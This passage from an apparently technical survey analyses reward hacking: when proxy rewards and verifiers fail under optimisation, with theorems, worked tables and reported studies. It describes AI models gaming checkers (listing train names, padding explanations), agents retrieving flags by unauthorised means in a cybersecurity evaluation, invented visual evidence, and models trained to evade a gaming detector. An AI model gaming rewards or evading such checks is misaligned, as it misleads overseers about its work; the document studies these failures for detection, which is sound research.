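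where Z is noise that is independent of P. Best-of-N selection looks only at P, so the noise in the chosen answer still averages zero. Its expected oracle score is therefore ρ times its expected proxy score. Selecting by the oracle itself would achieve the same expected maximum without the factor ρ, so the proxy keeps exactly a fraction ρ of the gain. In simulations, a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 kept 50.2% of it at N = 4,096.

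A weaker proxy then requires more computation but does no damage. Matching what a perfect verifier achieves with N candidates takes about N^(1/ρ²) candidates for very large N. Reddy M and Karmakar note that this formula overestimates the number needed at practical sizes. For ρ = 0.5 and N = 10, it gives 10,000 candidates, whereas the exact calculation gives fewer than 600.

The proof requires the noise to average zero even among the answers with the highest proxy scores. A blind spot breaks this assumption, since some of those answers score highly only because the proxy overrates them. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is an exploit with a proxy score of 6 and an oracle score of −3, and the others follow the normal model with ρ = 0.8.

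| N | Expected oracle score, normal errors only | Expected oracle score, with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 1.96 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 2.06 |
| 10,000 | 3.08 | −0.76 |
| 100,000 | 3.51 | −3.00 |

The exploit lowers the overall correlation only from 0.800 to 0.796. It is still selected whenever it is among the N candidates, which happens 10% of the time at N = 1,000 and 63% of the time at N = 10,000. A developer who tests N = 10, 100 and 1,000 would see the oracle score rise at every step, but the score collapses soon after, at larger N.

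Reddy M and Karmakar found results both worse and better than the normal model predicts. They used learned verifiers to choose among short computer programs and ran the programs to get the oracle score. In a domain of about ten billion programs, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 kept only 0.32 of the gain at N = 4,096. In a much smaller domain, the oracle score of the chosen programs peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, compared with 0.83 when programs were chosen by running them. Language-model judges did better than predicted on real coding problems. Their correlation with test results was only about 0.12, but they kept 0.74 of the gain at N = 32 because they were good at identifying the top answers. Predictions based on correlation can therefore be too low or too high, because correlation describes the whole sample and selection depends on the top of it.

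### What agreement on finitely many policies can show

These examples assume a particular exploit, but Skalse and colleagues ask what can be guaranteed about proxies in general. They call two rewards unhackable on a set of policies if the rewards never rank two policies from the set in opposite orders, though one reward may tie policies that the other ranks differently. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set identically, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

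The first theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" covers any policy set that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy close enough to it. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

The matching proxy from the previous section agrees with the oracle on A and B but scores C at 1 instead of 0. If a policy gives all three outputs some probability, moving 0.001 of that probability from A to C raises the proxy reward by 0.0006 and lowers the oracle reward by 0.0004. This generalizes because expected reward is linear in visit counts, so each reward increases fastest in one direction, which is the same at every policy. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other,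 and a small enough step stays inside any open set of policies. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid the problem, because those sets also contain open sets.

A proxy reward can be unhackable on a finite set of policies but hackable once more policies are allowed. Suppose Skalse and colleagues' household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If each room is either cleaned or not, there are eight plans, and the proxy never reverses the true order of any two, although it ties some that differ in true reward. This changes if plans can involve chance. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, earns an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. The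 proxy prefers the worse plan, so it is hackable.

According to Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, such exceptions always exist. For any reward and any finite set of policies, some other non-trivial reward is unhackable relative to the first but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the original reward into its negative. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the first tie is the exception. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. If they do, the first tie makes every policy tie, so the reward there is trivial.

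This limits what a developer can conclude from comparing a few checkpoints, the saved versions of a model during training. If the proxy and oracle rank twenty checkpoints in the same order, the proxy is unhackable on those twenty policies. The second theorem shows that a reward can pass this test and still differ from the oracle. The first theorem shows that any non-trivial reward that orders policies differently from the oracle is hackable once the set includes all the small variations around a policy. Those variations matter because training adjusts probabilities continuously.

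The first theorem doesn't strictly cover language models. A network with a trillion weights cannot represent every distribution over 10^1000 possible programs, so its policies do not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets without an open set allow exploitation and others don't. The core of the argument still applies to the network's weights. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bases its proof on the gradients of the two expected rewards. If these do not point in the same direction at some setting of the weights, some small enough step raises one reward and lowers the other.

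### Why even the true reward may not help

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an audit can be insufficient even if it collects more answers, measures more of their features and scores them with a perfect oracle. They study developers who find that a reward model favours some irrelevant feature, such as length, and subtract that feature's contribution. The developers want to know whether training on the corrected reward will give a better policy than training on the original.

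A score cannot always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one if it depends only on the joint distribution of the original proxy, the corrected proxy, the true reward and the measured features over the audited answers (Theorem 3.9). Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and the five measures from the first section.

The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The original proxy is the sum of all three, and the corrected proxy is confidence plus quality. In the audit data, the three numbers are independent and normally distributed. The audit data and all the rewards stay fixed, and only the reference policy (the starting model) changes. The proof uses four reference policies, which differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality.

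For normally distributed features, training under a KL penalty shifts their averages but not their correlations. Rewarding length also raises the average of every feature correlated with length, by the correlation divided by β. Removing the reward for length removes that increase. The table shows the effect of this correction for β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
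|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first case, the starting model's long answers tend to be worse, so rewarding length lowered quality, and removing that reward helps. In the last case, long answers tend to be better, so the misguided reward for length happened to raise quality. The audit data is the same in all four cases, so every score computed from it is the same too.

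This failure has a different cause from the lookup program's. The audit distribution in the proof covers every possible answer, and the auditor knows each one's true reward. But the auditor doesn't know how the starting model's features vary together, which determines what training will do. The theorem therefore applies most directly to public benchmarks that give a reward model a single score regardless of which model it will train. Lamparth and colleagues point to a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which the reward model with the highest score on one such benchmark, RewardBench, trained the weakest policy.

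If the audited answers come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can do better by weighting each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what training will produce. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gives. For example, with β at 0.1, the exploit with a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and a lead of one unit has a true probability of 69% after training. An audit of 1,000 answers misses this exploit nine times in ten and then estimates its probability at 0%. If the exploit appears once, the estimate is about 96%. Sampling from the trained policies as well removes the ambiguity in Theorem 3.9, as a later section explains.

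### Worst cases and typical cases

Both theorems show that bad cases exist, but not how common they are. Lamparth and colleagues chose the correlations in their four reference policies to produce four different outcomes. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their own definition arguably too strict. The definition counts a reversal of any size, including the loss of 0.0004 in the A, B, C example. It also counts behaviour that the proxy underrates, which optimisation is unlikely to find. In their example, a robot's reward may fail to value solving climate change, but the robot will not happen to solve it while learning to wash dishes.

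*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proposes a tolerance for small reversals, so that a reversal counts only if the gap is larger than ε on both scores. For errors in a model of the environment, the paper proves that planning over a short enough horizon keeps all reversals within this tolerance. A comparable guarantee for errors in the reward needs a limit on the size of the errors or on how far the policy moves.

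The theorems show that a clean audit alone cannot rule out a serious exploit. A developer also needs some further reason to think that the proxy's errors stay small on the outputs that training will favour. However, the theorems give no reason to assume that a given proxy has a serious exploit.

### When ordinary testing is enough

Ordinary testing is enough when the policy tested is the one in use. If a developer only wants to report how well a fixed model performs, 1,000 random answers estimate the mean gap between its reward and reference scores to within about 0.06 at 95% confidence, for scores between 0 and 1. An exploit that the model uses once in 10,000 attempts has little effect on that average, because nothing is making the exploit more frequent.

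A clean audit also remains informative if optimisation is weak. Choosing the best of N answers multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most N. A clean sample of 1,000 limits exploits to 0.3% of outputs, so the best of four answers is an exploit at most 1.2% of the time. With 100 answers the limit is 30%, and with 1,000 the audit provides no guarantee. Training with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the probability by at most exp(1/β). When β is 1, this factor is 2.7 and the limit rises to only 0.8%. When β is 0.1, the factor is 22,026 and the audit again provides no guarantee.

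A good correlation can provide a guarantee too, provided the policy stays close to the audited one. The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* presents a theorem of this kind for the definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. A version of it follows from the same decomposition as the normal model but does not require normal errors. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the starting policy,

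true improvement ≥ ρ × proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)

where χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y) measures how far the policy has moved. Dividing by π₀(y) makes any increase in a rare output expensive. Moving a tenth of the probability from one half of the starting distribution to the other gives a χ² of 0.04, so with ρ = 0.8 the last term is only 0.12. Raising the exploit from 1 in 10,000 to 69% gives a χ² of about 4,700, and the last term is about 41 standard deviations. The theorem then guarantees nothing.

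A developer can score every output when there are few enough. A model that sorts 10,000 support tickets into three categories has only 30,000 possible ticket-and-label pairs. If the proxy and oracle differ by at most 0.01 on every pair, a policy that maximises the proxy on those tickets is at most 0.02 below the best possible oracle reward, however strongly training optimises the proxy. This guarantee does not cover new tickets or errors in the oracle itself.

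## What if the oracle has the same blind spot?

The limits in the previous section assume that the oracle would reject an exploit if it scored one. If the oracle has the same omission as the reward, it would not reject the exploit, so those limits do not apply, however large the sample.

The omission can be simple. In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had to exploit a weakness in software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents obtained correct flags by unauthorised means. The published version of the test also checks that the agent used the intended weakness, but OpenAI's internal grader checked only the flag. A flag obtained by cheating is the same string as one obtained honestly, so a second program that compared strings would have agreed with the grader on every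 attempt. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

### A checker that accepts a list of answers

Logic puzzles are a case researchers can test from the outside. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that describe a set of trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A correct rule can take many forms, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with a reference rule, and accepts it if every label is right.

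This checker also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. Some models wrote the list in the form of a rule ("a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or …"), but it still identified trains by the names of their cars. Giving the model more puzzles would not reveal the problem, because the checker would accept a list for those too.

Helff and colleagues detect the lists with isomorphic perturbation testing. The model writes one answer to the original puzzle. The tester then gives every train and car a new name but keeps the colours, other attributes and labels the same. The checker applies the model's answer, unchanged, to both versions of the puzzle.

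| | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has a red car, train1 a blue one | t1 has a red car, t2 a blue one |
| Labels | train0 eastbound, train1 westbound | t1 eastbound, t2 westbound |
| Answer: "eastbound if it has a red car" | Passes | Passes |
| Answer: "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" | Passes | Fails, because neither name exists |

An answer that passes on the original puzzle but fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test relies only on the fact that names should not matter, so it needs no second judge or reference solution.

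Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The last column counts only answers that pass on the renamed puzzle.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
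| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0–14% |

GPT-5 nano used shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. It would appear to solve about 77% of the 250, and to be much better than GPT-5, if we used only the original checker.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but their counts support a weaker claim. Every model that used shortcuts had RLVR training, though two OLMo models with that training used none, and GPT-5 mini used none at low effort. The researchers also have to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B is more informative, because the second had a longer run of the same training and used 13 shortcuts, while the first used none.

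A controlled experiment gives the best evidence that the checker causes the behaviour. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as its reward and the other with the renamed version. In the run rewarded by the original checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The original checker's score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale that ends at 10. In the run rewarded by the renamed version, the gap stayed near zero.

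The near-zero gap in the second run is expected, because a list of names earns no reward there. It shows that renaming removes this shortcut, but the model could still have others. For example, a rule could describe each eastbound train by its exact attributes ("has a short red car and a long blue one, or …"). If no westbound train fits any description, the rule passes on both versions of the puzzle. Detecting this shortcut would require testing the rule on new trains labelled by the puzzle's hidden rule.

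Renaming also requires a model's answers to test. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls its method complementary because the method tests the verifier before any model trains on it.

### What an invariance test measures

Isomorphic perturbation testing is an example of an invariance test, which makes a change that should not affect the score and checks whether it does. Write the proxy's full error on an output as e(x) = proxy(x) − goal(x), and let T be a change that leaves what the output deserves the same. Then goal(x) and goal(T(x)) cancel:

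proxy(x) − proxy(T(x)) = e(x) − e(T(x))

The left side can be computed from the proxy alone, so the tester learns something about the proxy's full error without an oracle. A list of train names deserves 0 on both versions of the puzzle but scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so its errors are 1 and 0. If the two scores differ, at least one is wrong, though the tester can't tell which from this test. If the scores match, the errors are equal but could both be large.

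Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, apply the idea to language models that train against a judge model. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of an answer with a different format, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five with different wording in the same format. It then measures how far the judge's score falls on average in each case, and combines the two drops:

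G = format drop / (format drop + content drop)

The test flags an answer when G is above 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, people and the judge both rated an answer at about 8 out of 10. The drops were 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, so G is 0.35 and the answer passes. In another, the judge gave 8.2 and people gave 5.1. The format drop was 0.31 and the content drop was −0.12, meaning that rewording raised the score, so G is about 1.6. The paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1, but that holds only if neither drop is negative.

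The paper also states a theorem that a high G guarantees that the judge overrates the original answer by some minimum amount. The proof overlooks that the judge may underrate the reformatted version. Suppose an answer deserves 8 in any format, and the judge gives it 8 with bullet points, 6 without them and 7 when reworded. Then G is 2/3, and the theorem implies that the judge overrates the original by at least 1.5 points, but the judge's score of 8 is right. The format drop shows that the judge is inconsistent, but the mistake is in the score of 6.

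The variants must also keep the original meaning. Akter and colleagues check this with two other models. One measures how similar the variant is to the original, and the other tests whether each implies the other. When people reviewed 100 variants of each type, they considered 87% equivalent. The false-alarm rate is 6.2% for variants that pass the automatic checks but 18.3% for format variants that fail them. The test therefore doesn't need an oracle for quality, but it still needs a trustworthy way to decide whether two texts mean the same thing.

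### How well stress tests detect gaming

Two standard measures of a detector like this are precision, the share of flagged answers that are gamed, and recall, the share of gamed answers that it flags. For language models, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% in their abstract, but these figures match one of their 32 experimental conditions, in which GPT-4 judged summaries from a small model. Across all conditions, precision is 71.7% and recall is 75.2%. Human annotators considered about 205 of the 1,200 test answers (17%) gamed. At the overall rates, the detector finds about 154 of these and wrongly flags about 61 others.

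These figures come from the stress test combined with two other detectors, one of which tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ones. Removing the stress test lowers the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. The stress test contributes more than either of the other detectors, but those two achieve most of the performance without it.

For other reinforcement-learning tasks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, the reported precision is 78.4% and the recall is 81.7%, on 2,156 episodes labelled by experts. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, an earlier paper by the same authors (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), had already reported both numbers for a set of six detectors. Two of these compare the proxy with the true reward, and the others look for unusual rewards, unusual behaviour or tampering. None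 makes a change and scores the result again, so the numbers are not evidence about invariance tests.

The most useful result is recall broken down by type of exploit. Akter and colleagues collected 150 examples of each of three exploits that do not depend on format.

| Exploit | Stress test alone | Correlation with human scores | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
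| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with whatever the user says | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The equation above predicts this pattern. An invented citation is still false when a paragraph is rewritten as bullet points, so the judge overrates both versions by about the same amount and the errors cancel. Most of the recall on these exploits came from comparing the judge with people, who served as an oracle.

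An invariance test can therefore replace an oracle for exploits that stop working after some harmless change, provided the tester thinks of that change. Such tests take few resources, and a developer can run them on every output. The developer still needs an oracle when the exploit works even after the change, or when the score leaves out a requirement. In the sorting example, a developer could rename every customer and the program would still sort the list, publish it and earn full reward.

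Models can also be trained to evade an invariance test. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models with a description of the stress test and instructions to evade it, precision fell to 65.9% and recall to 68.7%.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Rubric-based training has both errors that a better judge would catch and errors that it would share. Mahmoud and colleagues separate them with two comparisons. In the first, the training judge and the panel of three frontier models mark the same answers against the same rubric. The paper calls their disagreements verifier failure. In the second, the panel compares answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. Disagreements between those two sets of verdicts point to limits in the rubric's design.

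For the first comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the trained model every 25 steps. They took the checklist items that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

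By the end of training a 7-billion-parameter model with the weaker judge, most of the newly credited items were ones the whole panel rejected. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters answered the medical questions better, but their share of rejected credits rose by a similar amount, about 25 percentage points.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judges gave credit when an answer met only part of an item, when it seemed to imply the required claim but never stated it, or when it mentioned a related topic instead of the exact point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. If two judges of such different quality fail in the same ways, the panel may too. The analysis includes only the 53,447 mistakes that all three panel models caught, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot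 rule out failures that the panel shares.

The second comparison revealed a problem that the stronger judge did not solve. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The panel's 1-to-7 ratings without the rubric show what had changed.

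| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight is for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% is for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion items that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance items satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The problem was milder on science questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.31 points with the stronger judge and 1.65 with the weaker one.

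The judges without a rubric were not neutral either. They were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of their preference for the starting model may reflect these instructions. A separate count of factual claims partly supports the judges. As the answers grew longer, they contained more incorrect claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Satisfying more inclusion items had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong.

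HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, shows that an oracle can be independent with respect to one fault but not another. HealthBench confirmed the verifier failure. With the weaker training judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the run with the stronger judge finished at 0.316. But inclusion items also make up 76.1% of HealthBench's weight. When the panel rated, without a rubric, answers to HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41, even though the HealthBench score had risen.

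### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the model in training, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the model's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. The model then computes how probable each answer is with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

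gap = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)]

Each logarithm is an average per token, so long answers do not count for more. If the average is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the model's ordinary answers have become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric. Those rubric-guided answers are a useful target because the panel scores them much higher. On medical questions, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it.

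In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weaker training judge, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked around the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. In medical runs with three sizes of model, the checkpoint where the gap peaked scored at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint on panel reward, while the one where the training reward peaked scored between 0.45 and 1.81 points below it.

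However, the gap misses whatever the rubric omits, because it is measured against answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though judges without a rubric rated that checkpoint's answers a full point lower than the starting model's. The gap can show when training has stopped bringing the model closer to the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes the goal well.

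### What makes a second oracle informative?

A second oracle helps more when its errors differ more from those of the first. Suppose two oracles each miss 10% of exploits, and their misses have correlation ρ. The chance that both miss an exploit is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation between misses | Exploits that both oracles miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

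The second row uses 0.21, the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of ten judge models. If every pair of judges had that correlation and their errors were of similar size, averaging ten of them would reduce random error only as much as averaging 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5 independent judges. No number of such judges could do better than 1 / 0.21 ≈ 4.8 independent ones. The correlation may also be higher on exploits than on ordinary answers, because an output that training selected for exploiting one judge's errors may well exploit a similar judge's errors too.

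Mahmoud and colleagues' panel shows that agreement among models is not a measure of their accuracy. Its three models come from different companies, and each matches the majority of the other two on 95–97% of checklist items. Against medical and science experts, each scores about 0.79 to 0.81 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails and equals 1 for a perfect match. Counting an item as failed only when all three models reject it gives about 0.80, no better than one model alone. The two comparisons use different measures and different answers, and the experts also disagree with one another, so not all of the gap reflects errors by the panel.

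A second oracle is more likely to make different errors if it uses different evidence. Another judge reading the sorted output can't tell whether a program published the customer list, but a record of the program's network traffic would show it. Similarly, a log of an agent's actions could show whether it obtained a flag honestly or stole it.

Such records cover the process as well as the outcome, which is useful when a wrong method can produce a correct result. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model answered a question about a chart correctly but supported its answer with visual details it had made up. Under a reward for the answer alone, this would count as a success.

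Process checks can be poor proxies too. Yao and colleagues trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, and compared three rewards. The table shows how often the oracle, a larger model, classified a 2-billion-parameter model's answers as reward hacking.

| What the reward checks | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer, with a strong bias towards refusal | 42.6% | 48.1% |
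| Also, keywords from the reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Also, keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Adding the keyword check for evidence made hacking more common, because a model can mention the right objects without basing its answer on the image. On chart questions, Yao and colleagues replaced this check with a vision-language model that judged whether the image supported the evidence, and hacking fell. But they also used this vision-language model as an oracle elsewhere in the study. If it also judged the final answers here, any mistake it made in both roles would have looked like an improvement. In some narrow tasks a program can check the process exactly, as the next section describes.

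Agents may also try to satisfy a process check by cheating further. In the July 2026 evaluation, agents that had read the published grading code wrongly believed that the internal grader also checked their method. According to OpenAI, this belief led many of them to continue their unauthorised activity after they had the correct flag.

### Is every oracle a proxy?

Each new oracle may have omissions of its own, so no chain of oracles can prove that a reward has no exploits. Mahmoud and colleagues check a training judge against a panel, and the panel against experts, who do not always agree. Yao and colleagues describe their oracle as "a proxy for human judgment".

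The objection is right that an imperfect oracle can't prove a reward correct, but it can still find errors. When two scores on the same scale disagree, at least one is wrong, and a person can then examine that case closely. Some faults can also be confirmed without another oracle to check the first. For example, records can show whether a program sent a file to a public website.

Researchers can also avoid the chain by planting a fault themselves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test environment that adds known biases to a judge and trains models on its scores. Because the researchers know which bias they added, they don't need a panel to recognise the resulting exploit when they test whether a detection method finds it. This measures how well the method finds planted biases, but real ones may be harder to find.

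The objection is strongest when the goal is unsettled. Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model gave medical answers that were more complete but much longer, and whether the added completeness is worth the length depends on who is asking and why. Adding more judges cannot settle this until the developer decides how much completeness matters compared with brevity. The false claims in those answers, however, are errors whatever the developer decides.

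## What happens when a model is trained on such a reward?

The formulas in earlier sections describe where training on a flawed reward would end if it ran to completion, but real runs stop sooner. To see what happens during a run, researchers need an oracle that scores every output, and most oracles are too expensive to use that much. Arunkumar and colleagues avoid this expense by training models to explain access-control decisions, because a program can score those explanations exactly.

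### An exact score for explanations

In this setting, an ordered list of rules allows or blocks each request, and the first matching rule applies. A request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, so there are 124,416 possible requests. To test whether some features explain a decision, the program holds them fixed and varies all the others. If the decision never changes, those features are sufficient. A minimal reason is a sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without making it insufficient, and a decision can have several minimal reasons.

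The model writes two to four sentences explaining a decision, and a fixed program picks out the features it cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward combines them:

exact reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) − penalties

The penalties apply to explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision. Late in a training run, one explanation cited eight features, but only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, so it earned 2 × 0.375 / 1.375 ≈ 0.55.

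The researchers then built seven types of flawed verifier, each with one part of this calculation broken. Before training any model on them, they wrote test explanations for 60 requests. Some explanations cited exactly the right features. Others cited half of them, all ten features, none, or only irrelevant ones, and some stated the wrong decision. The researchers scored these explanations with the flawed and exact verifiers to measure each flawed verifier's gap and selection error.

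| Verifier | Flaw | Mean absolute gap | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 0.629 | 0.504 |
| Noisy, 30% | Misreads whether each feature is cited 30% of the time | 0.271 | 0.308 |
| Sufficiency | Checks that the cited features settle the decision, but ignores extra ones | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Noisy, 15% | As above, 15% of the time | 0.156 | 0.143 |
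| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.090 | 0.132 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| Noisy, 5% | As above, 5% of the time | 0.051 | 0.043 |
| Coarse features | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| Model judge | A language model picks out the cited features | not reported | 0.090 (later audit) |

The outcome-only verifier does no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. The sufficiency verifier picks the worse explanation about one time in five. It gives the explanation with eight features a full score, because a set of features that determines the decision still determines it after the model adds more.

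### Four results of training

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on example explanations. They then trained it for 150 steps on one verifier at a time, while the exact verifier scored every output without influencing the training. The final test used 96 cases from rule sets the model had not trained on. The true reward, which is the exact verifier's score, started at 0.731.

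| Verifier used as reward | True reward after training | Verifier's score minus true reward, late in training | Steps without a training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0 | 11, 24 |
| Outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 | −0.314, −0.375 | 16, 4 |
| Model judge | 0.865 | +0.036 | 26 |
| Coarse features | 0.844, 0.806 | +0.017, 0.000 | 9, 12 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.821 | −0.031 | 0 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | +0.233 | 137 |
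| Recall-only | 0.692 | +0.470 | 75 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | −0.154, −0.162 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | +0.458, +0.560 | 68, 51 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.641 | −0.199 | 0 |

Where a table cell has two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds. The sufficiency verifier produced the clearest reward hacking. On the 96 test cases of its first run, it scored the trained model at 0.940, although the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with useless features, because adding one usually could not lower the score, while leaving out a needed feature could. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. Meanwhile, the explanations became slightly shorter, so a developer watching only their length would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier also led to padding,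 as the researchers had predicted.

The outcome-only verifier barely trained the model. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and received a reward of 1, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight explanations scored the same and gave no training signal. The verifier's score was perfect, while the true reward fell to 0.714, too close to the starting value to count as a clear loss.

Noise weakened training without giving the model anything to exploit. At 15% and 30% noise, the model ended below its starting point, but the verifier's score fell further than the true reward, so the training scores made the model look worse than it was.

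The verifier with outdated rules did no measurable harm. Its gap was 0.057 in the audit but more than 0.3 by the end of training, so the trained model's outputs, not the test explanations, showed how large the gap could become.

### Why ranking and direction matter more than the size of the gap

Training compares answers within a group, so a verifier that scores every explanation 0.35 too low doesn't change any answer's advantage. A much smaller error can do damage if it scores a padded explanation above a precise one, because the next update then makes padding more common.

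Whether a verifier scores an output too high or too low matters because training changes how often the model produces outputs like it. If the verifier overrates a bad explanation, the model produces more like it, and the error affects more of the training data. Underrating a good explanation loses good answers, but the error affects less of the training data over time because the model produces fewer such explanations.

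Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their runs in one equation. The damage is how far the true reward ended below the average for the two models trained on the exact reward, which was 0.871:

damage ≈ slope × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

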